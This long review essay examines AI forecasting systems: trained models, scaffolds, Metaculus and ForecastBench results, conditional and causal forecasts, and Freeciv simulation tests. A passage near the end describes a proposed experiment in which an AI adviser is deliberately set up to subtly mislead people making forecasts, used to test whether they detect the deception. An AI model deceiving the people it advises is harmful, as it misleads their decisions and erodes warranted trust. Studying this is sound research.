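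*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared single forecasts from a trained model with the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model. On 293 Metaculus questions, the trained model scored 0.179 and the untrained model's median scored 0.239. A model from the same family with seven times as many weights scored 0.211.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic used the same approach on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Before training, Mantic ran its usual research on about 10,000 generated questions and stored the results. The model then described the scenarios in which each event could happen and how likely each scenario was over time, and software used this to calculate the probability that the event would happen by the deadline. On backtested questions from Metaculus's tournament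 in the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's log score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. On this scale, always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The improvement is equivalent to assigning the actual outcome a probability of 69% instead of 65%.

| Experiment | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Brier score | 0.215 | 0.190 |
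| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Brier score | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | Metaculus baseline score | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Favourite outcome correct | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B | Calibration error | 0.185 | 0.128 |

All five are backtests that the developers ran themselves. In each, training improved the model, and that result is more convincing than the claims to have beaten larger models. Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so neither model showed any skill on these questions, which the team had selected because the market price did not clearly favor either outcome. The market price scored about 0.19.

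OpenForecaster, which has only 8 billion weights, had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 questions that Chandak and colleagues generated from newspapers not used in training. On 449 questions written by people on Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b was clearly better. The newspaper questions probably favoured OpenForecaster because they were generated in much the same way as its training questions.

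Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight V4* reports that the company's latest model scored 0.163 in its own backtest on Polymarket questions from early 2026, against 0.178 for GPT-5.4. Its results table gives no margins of error. The company's *Foresight-32B* reports that an early version scored 0.199 on 251 questions that were still open when it was tested, against 0.205 for OpenAI's o3. In the 2025 study, a gap of 0.011 on five times as many questions was significant only at the 5% level, so this 0.006 lead could easily be luck.

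Better evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark the company doesn't run. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reports that Foresight-v3 ranked fourth there on 6 July, with a Brier Index of 67.7 against 69.3 for the superforecasters. This is impressive for a model that runs on a single graphics processor. But entrants receive market prices, so the ranking doesn't show how much the training contributed.

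In *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting*, the author trained OpenAI's o4-mini and entered it alongside simpler bots in a live four-week MiniBench contest in autumn 2025. The trained model did better on numeric questions, with an average of 14.6 against 9.3, but worse on yes-or-no questions and overall. The author has only low to medium confidence in the result because there were few questions.

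### Calibration, evidence or knowledge?

Much of the improvement is in calibration, which developers can also improve with less computing power by fitting a recalibration formula to earlier questions. In the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues, the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Correcting the initial gap (0.2175 before rounding) improves the Brier score by at least 0.2175², or 0.047, which is about 70% of the total improvement of 0.068. A recalibration formula would have achieved somewhat less, since part of the gap on 293 questions is chance. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for a direct comparison between training and recalibration with the same data and computing power.

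Recalibration can't explain all the improvement from training, because it doesn't normally change which outcome a model considers most likely, and Ye and colleagues' model chose the right outcome more often after training. To find out why, they compared the trained and untrained versions by giving one the evidence the other had gathered. The trained version found more useful evidence and also made better use of the evidence it received. Afifi and colleagues also let their model search during training. After training, it tried fewer searches per question (2.25 instead of 3.8) and submitted a forecast almost every time, instead of 79% of the time.

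In one example from OpenForecaster, training improved the model's reading of a question. The model had to predict who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on foreign exchange visitors. According to the background provided with the question, such orders come from the Secretary of State. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, with 95% confidence, because the articles mentioned her. After training, it correctly answered Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, with 70% confidence.

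Mantic's results also suggest that training mainly improves the use of evidence. Its model gained 7 points when it had the stored research and the scenario tools, but only 3 without them. The comparison doesn't separate the research from the tools, so either could explain the larger gain.

Training may also add a little knowledge, such as how rarely proposed events happen by their deadline. In the tournament before Mantic's test, only 18.8% of comparable questions resolved "yes", and forecasting 18.8% every time would have scored 22.3. A model that has learned such a rate will do well on similar questions but badly on questions selected differently. Lightning Rod suggests that its models learn cause and effect, but accuracy on past events doesn't show whether they learn this or just which kinds of events usually happen.

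### Does the skill carry over?

Gains from training on one type of question don't always carry over to another. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved open-ended forecasts, and training only on open-ended questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. Training on a mixture improved both. On their validation questions, OpenForecaster improved on world news but not on sport, though each group had only 20 to 37 questions.

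Calibration seems to carry over more widely. After forecasting training, OpenForecaster's stated confidence was also more accurate on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on two tests of academic reasoning. A developer could use this to make a model answer "I don't know" whenever its confidence falls below 10%, which would reduce invented facts. Stating confidence accurately is one part of honesty, but these results don't show that the model would still do so if it had a reason not to, because the training always rewarded accurate reports.

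There is little evidence about long horizons. The training questions in *Future-as-Label* were about events days or weeks away, and Afifi and colleagues trained on questions about events at most 90 days away. Chandak and colleagues checked whether OpenForecaster's forecasts for events up to 2028 contradicted one another. Their main text reports a 44% improvement on the arbitrage measure, but their detailed results show only 15%. On the simplest check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the trained model was 46% worse.

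## Does dedicated forecasting work outlast general progress in AI?

A good scaffold seems to put a forecasting system roughly six months to a year ahead of the same underlying model with a simple prompt. A sceptic would say that dedicated work can only ever give a short lead like this, because forecasting skill rises with general capability and the next model erases the lead. On that view, someone who wants better forecasts in 2028 could simply wait.

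There is strong evidence that general progress in AI drives most of the improvement in forecasting. But dedicated work can still matter after a better model arrives, because developers can often move a scaffold to the new model, and some of the work produces things that no model supplies.

### The bitter lesson

The sceptical view echoes "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton described how researchers in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but methods that relied on large amounts of computation, through search or learning, then overtook these programs. For example, chess programs that encoded human strategy lost to programs that examined far more moves.

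In forecasting, an instruction to find a base rate before reading the news is human knowledge borrowed from superforecasters, while training a model on 50,000 resolved questions relies on computation. The lesson therefore counts against handwritten procedures much more than against dedicated work in general. Finnveden predicted in his 2024 essay for Forethought that future forecasters would still use base rates, but as a flexible input with no fixed step for finding them. Systems that choose their next search after reading the last result have already moved in that direction.

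### The record of the plain bots

Metaculus's own bots all use the same short prompt, so they are a useful test of how well a model forecasts with little help. The table shows the best of these bots in each tournament, excluding one that used a modified search process and came tenth in autumn 2025.

| Season | Underlying model | Place |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th of 55 |
| October–December 2024 | o1-preview | 6th of 44 |
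| January–March 2025 | o1 | 1st of 45 |
| April–June 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Autumn 2025 | – | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th of 173 |

For the first year, a plain bot with a new model beat nearly every start-up and hobbyist. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the early 2025 results for Metaculus, concluded that the underlying model mattered most and that scaffolding helped only slightly. Metaculus drew the same conclusion from the next tournament. The plain GPT-4o bot also fell from 4th to 17th, then to 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, as better models entered. Its ageing knowledge and new question types probably contributed.

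The early rankings make scaffolds look worse than they were, because o1 and o3 were expensive and most rivals used cheaper models. Comparisons on the same model are fairer, and Metaculus made several for April–June 2025. The winning bot, which used o3 alongside other models, beat the plain o3 bot by 5,899 points to 5,131, a difference of about 2 points a question and within the margin of error. TomL2bot averaged 9.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 4.6 for the plain bot on that model, though the margins of error overlapped here too. Its maker, who had written the plain bots' original prompts while working at Metaculus, spent much of his effort improving the final prompt. Few other bots beat their plain equivalents.

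Scaffolds looked much better in autumn 2025, when the five best scaffolded bots beat the plain bot on the same model by 5 to 11 points a question. Metaculus concluded from its survey of bot makers that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses a leading model. That is partly true by definition, because if all the bots run on one model, the model can't explain any difference between them, however much it helps them all. The 5-to-11-point gap doesn't have this problem because it compares bots with and without a scaffold.

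In spring 2026, none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten for the first time, but this is weaker evidence for the lasting value of dedicated forecasting work than it seems. Metaculus left its bots unchanged all season, while other developers could upgrade theirs. Nine of the ten highest-scoring bots in its survey used GPT-5.4, a newer model than the best plain bots had. The field had also grown, and the best plain bot finished about a tenth of the way down the ranking in both autumn and spring. The larger change came before autumn. In mid-2025, only one of 54 outside bots beat the best plain bot, compared with 17 of 111 in spring 2026.

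### How closely does forecasting follow general capability?

General models have improved at forecasting without much help from forecasting specialists. In October 2024, the median forecast of the general public ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters. A year later it ranked 22nd, according to Bastani and colleagues. They estimated that language models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year.

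Nobody seems to have published an up-to-date correlation between forecasting scores and general capability. The nearest evidence is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which compared 17 AI benchmarks. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. If forecasting scores follow the same pattern, a generally better model will usually forecast better too. But a correlation of 0.68 implies that the better of two models on one benchmark will be the worse on a different kind of benchmark about a quarter of the time.

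Waiting for the next model improves forecasts on average, but a particular upgrade may add nothing. On the June 2026 leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, GPT-5 scored 13.7, almost the same as the older o3's 13.6. GPT-5.2 scored 13.4 on its high reasoning setting, below GPT-5.1's 16.1 on the same setting.

### Converting points into months

Metaculus estimates that the best plain models gain about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a scaffold that adds 5 points matches about 6 months of general progress (5 ÷ 0.9), and one that adds 11 points matches about 12 months. The often-quoted figure of nine months comes from the middle of this range. A lead of 8 points is like giving 60% to an outcome that the plain bot gives 55%.

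In Bridgewater's backtest, averaging ten runs and recalibrating the result improved the Brier score by 0.0106. At the ForecastBench rate of improvement, 0.016 a year, that roughly equals eight months of general progress. This agrees with the earlier calculation, which is encouraging, but both use questions from a short period and assume a steady trend.

There are good reasons to treat nine months as a loose estimate:

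- The 5 to 11 points describe the best five bots, and winners tend to be lucky. If forty equally good bots had competed with the margins of error seen in spring 2026, the top five would have averaged about 3.5 points above the mean through luck alone. The typical scaffold is also worth less than the best ones.
- A peer score depends on who else enters, so a point in the autumn tournament may not equal a point on the leaderboard used for the monthly trend.
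- The trend may not be a straight line. Astral Codex Ten extended it to July 2026 and added nine months for scaffolding, which put the best systems at about 31, against 36 for the Pros. Without the nine months, plain models should have been at about 23. The best one on the June leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5, was at 19.5, almost four months behind the line, although newer models may not yet have been listed.

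Buying more computation can have a similar effect to building a scaffold, and the user only has to change a model's reasoning setting. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models on both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better on the higher one. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 on the high setting and 4.6 on the standard one, a difference equal to more than seven months of progress at the usual rate. The gap was only 2.3 points on the main leaderboard, so the spring figure probably overstates the benefit.

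The nine-month figure also describes the systems of autumn 2025. Several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that nine months was too low. A later post there describes general models as "only about six months behind" specialised ones, but gives no data. Both figures fall within the original range of 6 to 12 months, so they don't show that the lead has shrunk.

### Does the next model erase the lead?

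Suppose a scaffold adds 8 points to any model, and plain models gain 0.9 points a month. If the developer never changes the underlying model, plain models will overtake the system in about nine months. If the developer switches to each new model as it appears, the system will stay about nine months ahead unless the scaffold adds less to better models.

Some parts of a scaffold seem to lose their value as models improve. Recalibration helped older models but not clearly Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Murphy's running note didn't help GPT-5.4. These parts make up for weaknesses that model developers may fix.

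Other parts become more useful as models improve. A model that can follow a long investigation gains more from opening web pages and running further searches. Metaculus reports that models have become clearly better at using forecasting software since autumn 2025, which would explain why scaffolds fell short in early tournaments and helped in later ones. Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute ranked first among AI systems on ForecastBench in July 2026, had kept much the same design since January, though its developers had refined how it gathers and organises information.

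The sceptic is therefore right about any fixed system, but not about dedicated forecasting work as a whole. A team that keeps funding updates to its scaffold may hold its lead for years, though the lead could still narrow if general AI agents learn to do the same research unprompted.

### What the Cup winner cost

Jeffrey Liang's cheap bot, built in under 150 hours, won the Metaculus Cup and was also leading a separate AI-only contest when the Hindustan Times reported the win. In spring, seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists. Among the makers Metaculus surveyed in mid-2025, the correlation between hours spent on a bot and its score was only 0.20, and by autumn it was 0.08.

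This is stronger evidence against expensive programmes than against dedicated work. The best plain Metaculus bot came 33rd in the spring Cup, while Preseen's specialised system came third. A modest amount of the right work seems to help, but spending far more doesn't reliably improve results further. In the autumn survey, everyone who reported at least 80 hours of work won a prize, and most of those who won nothing had spent very little time, which suggests that returns begin to fall somewhere around 80 hours.

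Liang's costs also leave out much of what makes such a cheap bot possible. AI companies had already spent billions on the underlying models. Metaculus publishes a template bot and surveys of what other developers have tried. It also gives entrants in its bot tournaments free access to models and search, with help from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although Liang may not have used this access for the Cup. Philanthropic grants paid for some of this shared infrastructure, so his success partly reflects dedicated forecasting programmes, even though it seems to make them unnecessary.

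A funder also could not have picked the winning bot in advance and paid only for the 150 hours it took to build. If each of the 111 outside bots in the spring tournament took 60 hours to build, their makers spent over 6,600 hours in total, and only the results showed which of them had spent their time well. A contest with $50,000 in prizes is a cheap way to test that many designs. By comparison, a grant of several million dollars to one team for better accuracy on questions a few months ahead looks like poor value.

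### Two tests for lasting work

Finnveden proposes two tests for whether a project will matter in the long run. The problem should be one that extra computing power won't solve by default and that industry doesn't already have strong reasons to work on. He says work on AI agents that carry out long tasks fails the second test, because companies will do it anyway with far more money. Forecasting in 2026 does roughly as follows on the two tests.

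| Work | Will more computing power solve it? | Does industry already want to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | No | Wants the results, but may not pay |
| Automatically generated questions | Mostly | Increasingly |
| Models trained only on old text | Only partly | Probably not |
| Private data | No | Yes |
| Scaffolds | Largely | Yes |
| Tests of whether advice deserves trust | No | Only partly |

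Benchmarks stay useful as AI improves because building them takes calendar time. Nobody in 2030 will be able to collect superforecasters' honest forecasts of events in 2026. ForecastBench still depends on human forecasts from July 2024, which shows how valuable such a record can be and how much value it loses when nobody renews it. Finnveden adds that a good benchmark can inspire improvements for years.

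He also recommended generating questions automatically, because more computing power would then produce more training data. His main worry in 2024 was that models weren't yet good enough to do this. OpenForecaster has since shown that they are, and any AI company could generate questions the same way. The method has lasted, but another set of short-range questions would add little, and each set becomes less useful for testing once new models have trained on the answers.

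Models trained only on old text are a better prospect. A developer could train a model on text in date order and save a copy at the end of each year. Researchers could then use the 2015 copy to forecast the next ten years and score the forecasts immediately. Dating the text is hard because websites change. Finnveden suggests looking for pages in old archives of the web, checking their metadata, or using a model to estimate their age. Mistaking a new page for an old one is the worse error, because it can give a copy information from after its cutoff, while the opposite mistake only wastes some text. Training in date order might also make the model worse, and a developer must commit to it before a large training run, so small trials need to come first. Two years later, Forethought still gave such models as an example of the most useful near-term investment in forecasting. AI companies have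 little commercial reason to build a model without information about the past decade.

Private data passes the first test but fails the second. Mantic gives its system paywalled specialist datasets, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' past predictions, according to the Hindustan Times. More computing power can't replace information a model never sees, so the advantage could last. But hedge funds already pay for private data, and it benefits nobody else while it stays private. Scaffolds largely fail both tests, though the people who build them learn skills they can use on later models.

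Finnveden proposes an experiment to test trust, using questions that resolve within a year. People would make forecasts with an AI adviser, which a team would sometimes set up to mislead them subtly. Once the outcomes were known, researchers could see which kinds of argument had helped and whether people had noticed the deception. If an adviser can fool people about the next year, they have little reason to trust similar advice about the next twenty years. Companies want customers to trust their products, but they have less reason to publish cases where that trust is misplaced.

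A temporary lead can still help persuade people. An early system that impresses a government or an AI company might lead it to invest in better ones, even if the original is obsolete within a year. Finnveden is only moderately convinced by this argument. Officials may judge AI by how clever it seems overall, in which case a special demonstration of forecasting would change few minds.

### When AI builds the tools

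Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* strengthens the sceptical case. It argues that model quality was the main obstacle to such tools in 2024, but that by 2026 a larger one was that nobody had put in the work to build them. That obstacle should shrink too as AI takes over research and software development. With enough computing power, a group of AI agents might need only a day to build a scaffold that took Liang 150 hours, and they could test hundreds of designs instead of one.

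If so, it makes sense to postpone work that machines will soon do easily, and to start now on work that can only move as fast as people or events allow. Forethought suggests collecting human judgments about what wise decisions look like, and recording how researchers discuss problems that AI might later help with. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should publish evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building rival ones.

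Forecasting needs dedicated work less than most of the field does. Forethought expects automated research to improve forecasting without much difficulty, because forecasts can be checked against outcomes, investors are already interested, and a strong track record should attract users. By that reasoning, a funder who cares about lasting effects should put less into forecasting accuracy and more into subjects such as philosophy, where it is hard to tell a real insight from one that is only satisfying.

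The argument assumes that someone with enough computing power will choose to use it this way. AI companies, governments and large funders may have other priorities, which is why Forethought recommends building their interest early. Finnveden suggests starting projects inside the AI companies, where staff can plan around unreleased models, so new releases are less likely to make their work obsolete. If a government has to decide about a dangerous system before good forecasters become cheap to build, even a nine-month lead could be worth paying for.

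## Does the skill carry over to the questions that decisions turn on?

One ForecastBench question in September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The question is clearly worded and soon resolved, but no decision depends on the answer. Bastani and colleagues, who give this example, accept that their benchmark covers only part of forecasting ability.

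Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to agree to slow AI down, in a deal enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%, according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander did not accept these answers, because he suspects that such questions fall outside the range where the systems have been shown to work. Even a perfect forecast of whether the treaty will happen wouldn't tell a minister whether to pursue it. That depends on whether both countries would comply, what the treaty would change, how large the danger is without it, how fast AI will improve, and how China would respond to an offer.

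### If one thing happens, how likely is another?

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event given that another happens. It equals the chance of both events divided by the chance of the condition. If there is a 2% chance that two countries sign a treaty, and a 1.2% chance that they sign one and still comply five years later, then the chance that they still comply after five years if they sign is 1.2 ÷ 2, or 60%. When the condition is unlikely, small errors in these estimates change the answer a lot. If the 1.2% should have been 0.8%, the answer is 40%.

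According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The blog gives no figures, and the institute doesn't appear to have published the result. Its staff expected the skill to improve gradually and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters in 2026. They were working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

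A benchmark of conditional forecasts needs many questions, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, researchers must ask 1,000 questions to get about 100 they can score.

Consistency checks can reveal errors in a model's forecasts before the outcomes are known. Suppose a model gives a bill a 40% chance of passing, and gives a new data centre a 30% chance of being built if the bill passes and an 80% chance if it fails. The overall chance that the data centre is built must then be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%. If the model gives 75% when asked directly, at least one of its numbers is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports how well seven leading models followed this rule. The least consistent was about 4.5 times worse than the most consistent, and longer reasoning made no difference. Answers that contradicted each other were also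 more likely to be wrong.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much models' forecasts of events based on stock returns contradicted one another by calculating the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them. The forecasts contradicted one another more when the events had more logical links between them, and irrelevant details in the question could make the contradictions ten times larger. This is a bad sign for policy questions, which usually involve many linked events and much irrelevant detail.

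### What would the choice itself change?

A conditional forecast can be perfectly accurate and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose voters tend to vote for a certain party when the economy is already weak, and the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong on election day.

| Economy on election day | Chance the party wins | Chance of recession if it wins | Chance of recession if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
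| Weak | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Strong | 20% | 10% | 15% |

The party lowers the risk of recession by five percentage points whether the economy is weak or strong. But four fifths of its wins come in a weak economy, so the chance of recession given a win is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Four fifths of its losses come in a strong economy, so the chance of recession given a loss is 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 15% = 25%. A voter who compared 50% with 25% would wrongly conclude that the party doubles the risk.

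A *causal forecast* estimates what the choice would change. Here, the forecaster finds the chance of recession in each of the two kinds of economy, then averages them using the same weights whoever wins. This gives a 35% chance of recession if the party wins (the average of 60% and 10%) and 40% if it loses.

Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Astral Codex Ten that AI could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the country is at war, produce 1,024 combinations. That is too many to ask a panel of people to forecast, but an AI system could forecast them all, with money as the only added cost. At least one company tries something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works.

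The method works only if the conditions include everything important that affects both the choice and the outcome. If voters are reacting to early signs of a banking crisis that isn't on the list, the forecasts will still attribute the crisis's effects to the party. Adding every available condition can also give the wrong answer, because some of them may be results of the choice. If the party prevents recessions by raising public spending, a forecaster who holds spending fixed will find no effect from the party. The true effect in the example is only five points, so modest errors in the separate forecasts could hide or reverse it.

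FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes separate tools for the two kinds of question. One forecasts what happens if the world turns out a certain way, and the other compares options when the user controls the choice, such as how much to fund a project. Separating them removes an ambiguity in what the user is asking, but it doesn't show that the causal answers are right. People see the result of only the option they choose, so they can't check the comparison directly.

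### Replaying history in Freeciv

Researchers can get round this with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which rival civilisations expand, trade and fight. They can save a game, change one thing, and let the computer play out both versions.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) piloted this test for the Forecasting Research Institute in *ForecastBench-Sim*, and they call the pilot a demonstration. They gave models a written report of a game at turn 60 and asked for forecasts of events 30 to 210 turns later. They then made one of two changes to the game, turning a civilisation's government into a republic or giving it 500 gold, and compared each model's forecasts with and without information about the change. For all nine models, this information brought the average forecast closer to what happened in the altered game. This shows that the models used the information, but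 not that they estimated the size of the effect well.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested effect sizes directly. They used 475 game worlds and eleven kinds of change, including gifts of money and altered attitudes between civilisations. For each saved game they ran an unchanged version, a repeat of it, a version with the real change and one with a trivial "placebo" change. Their main measure, *capture*, is

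1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always predicts no effect scores 0. Suppose a change adds 100 gold to a treasury. A model that predicts an extra 250 gold is wrong by 150 and scores −0.5, even though it got the direction right.

All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting, so predicting no effect would have been better. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine of the others scored around −0.3 or lower. Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance but overestimated their size. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of predictions in the right direction were more than twice the real effect. The models also tended to change their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real change. A minister who asked such a system about five policies might get a confident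 prediction of an effect for each, including some that do nothing.

Random variation between runs explains only part of this, since the researchers estimate that a forecaster with full knowledge of the game could score 0.39. Missing knowledge seems to matter more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and 0.13 when the researchers gave it tools and a manual covering the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. That is encouraging for fields with well-understood mechanisms, such as parts of epidemiology, but nobody has a comparable manual for relations between the US and China.

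Results from a game may not carry over to politics, especially since Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules and don't adapt as people would. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between models' accuracy in the game and their accuracy on ForecastBench's dataset questions. But that correlation is for ordinary forecasts, and nobody can check causal forecasts in the same way.

### Decades ahead

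Evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce. Good Judgment points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten identifies one study that followed forecasts for 25 years, and its forecasters were human.

Forecasts about the game Freeciv can be checked immediately, and they get less accurate the further ahead they look. The nine models in the pilot had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is worse than always saying 50%. A game turn doesn't correspond to any fixed period of real politics, so these scores can't show how many years ahead an AI forecast remains useful.

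More capable models may not make better distant forecasts of things that grow quickly. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 29 models for a range of possible values instead of a single probability. In short-range forecasts of the strategy game Freeciv, more capable models gave more accurate ranges, with a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At 210 turns the correlation was −0.42, meaning more capable models tended to be less accurate.

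The researchers then created artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them. Here too the more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. They did better (0.61) when growth was steady before the same kind of fall. The stronger models had recognised the exponential trend and raised the top of their forecast range to follow it, so their forecasts were the furthest off when the trend ended.

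The same reversal appeared in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. More capable models forecast more accurately two weeks ahead but less accurately 20 weeks ahead. This is the strongest of the real-world tests because it covers every season with usable data. The researchers chose their examples from COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation knowing that growth had stopped, so those cases can't show how often models fail in this way.

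Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but did not help with hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions hide such mistakes. Suppose two systems both give a 70% chance of more than 1,000 measles cases, but one gives a 10% chance of more than 3,000 and the other gives a 10% chance of more than 300,000. They would score the same on a question about the 1,000 mark but give a health department very different advice on how many hospital beds to plan for. Merrill and colleagues found that the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv worlds. The tests used models without search or a scaffold, so a full forecasting system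 might catch some of these errors.

Finnveden recommended training models only on old text, which would allow long-range forecasting tests on real history. The article *Talkie* describes a model of the same name, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and others trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English from before 1931. In principle, researchers could test its forecasts against the 95 years that followed. Its makers have claimed that it can forecast, but Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* objects that they haven't released the evidence needed to reproduce the experiment. Talkie is also small by current standards, with 13 billion parameters, so even a clear failure would reveal little about how far ahead the best systems can forecast.

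### One in a hundred or one in a thousand?

For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, a 0.1% risk means an expected loss of $1 billion and a 1% risk means $10 billion. A government might reasonably ignore the smaller risk but spend heavily on preventing the disaster if the risk were 1%. Yet forecasts of 0.1% and 1% would get almost the same Brier score, whether or not the disaster happened.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 0.1% forecast of a disaster scores 0.000001 if the disaster doesn't happen, and a 1% forecast scores 0.0001. If it does happen, they score 0.998 and 0.980. The 0.1% forecast scores slightly better nearly every time, but worse by about 180 times as much when the disaster happens. If the true risk is 1% and both forecasters answer 100 independent questions like this, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens. The forecaster who said 0.1% then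 gets the better score, despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

Ranking the two forecasts correctly 95% of the time, whichever is right, takes roughly 1,000 independent cases. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes over 20,000. History doesn't contain 1,000 independent chances of nuclear war, and a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting such small probabilities. Systems that limit how low their forecasts can go, as Murphy's does at 2%, can't express them.

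Simulations can supply the missing disasters. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same Freeciv game many times with different random events and scoring forecasts of an event against how often it happens. In existing runs, they found that about half of the treasury values at the longest horizons fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts. But a simulation contains only the disasters that its rules allow, and much of the dispute about something like an engineered pandemic is over what those rules should be.

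### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2025, Nate Silver guessed that machines would need 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Metaculus Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten, and a bot won. A later post on the blog says top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during 2026. That forecast should not count as a miss until mathematicians have confirmed a solution.

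One explanation is that these misses share a single cause. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of five AI milestones and all five happen. If the milestones are independent and the estimates are right, the chance of this is 1 in 100,000, so the forecaster is almost certainly bad at the subject. But if all five depend on whether one training method keeps working, and the method had a 10% chance of doing so, all five will happen one time in ten. On this view, forecasters were unlucky between 2022 and 2026 and should do better from now on.

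The other explanation is that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting a little works badly for forecasting AI. A forecaster who trusted one big idea, that more computing power keeps producing better models, would have done better. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who described the next five years of AI in a 2021 blog post and got most of it right. Even he expected American limits on chip exports to China only in mid-2024, and they came in late 2022. But many people made bold predictions in 2021, and people remember his because it succeeded.

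The timing of the errors favours the second explanation. Forecasters who had been unlucky once should have adjusted and then erred in both directions, yet Astral Codex Ten describes them as too low every year. The evidence isn't strong, because lists of failed forecasts tend to leave out cases where AI fell short of the forecast. The measles results show that following the trend isn't a safe rule either. A forecaster has to know whether the cause of the growth will last, and AI systems often neglect this. FutureSearch's *btf2 dataset release* reports that its agents extend historical rates without checking whether the process that produced them is still going on.

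Alexander asked the institute's staff whether an AI forecaster could be told to assume that AI will advance quickly. They replied that the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow. He could instead ask for a conditional forecast, such as whether a policy would help if superintelligence arrives by 2030, but that requires another skill, which the systems haven't yet demonstrated.

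### Can anyone score strategic analysis?

*Telling the Future* argues that a decision-maker needs to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. An analysis that explains this can't be scored against a single outcome, so researchers test parts of it instead.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* reports experiments on whether the best system's advantage comes from its research or from its judgment of what it finds. FutureSearch also examined its agents' written reasoning for their worst forecasts. Some agents imagined the most dramatic version of an event and overlooked that a mild version would be enough for a "yes". Others worked out the right answer and then gave a probability that contradicted it. These checks can reveal faulty reasoning, but they still start with questions that have known answers.

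Li and colleagues used Freeciv to test whether models understand the other players. They asked models to rank civilisations by traits such as aggression, which the game records but doesn't display. GLM-5.3, the best model at forecasting quantities, did no better than guessing. They also had some models predict intermediate steps before the final answer. In 4.7% to 9.5% of cases, the final answer beat a simple trend but the steps leading to it did not, so the model may have been right for the wrong reasons.

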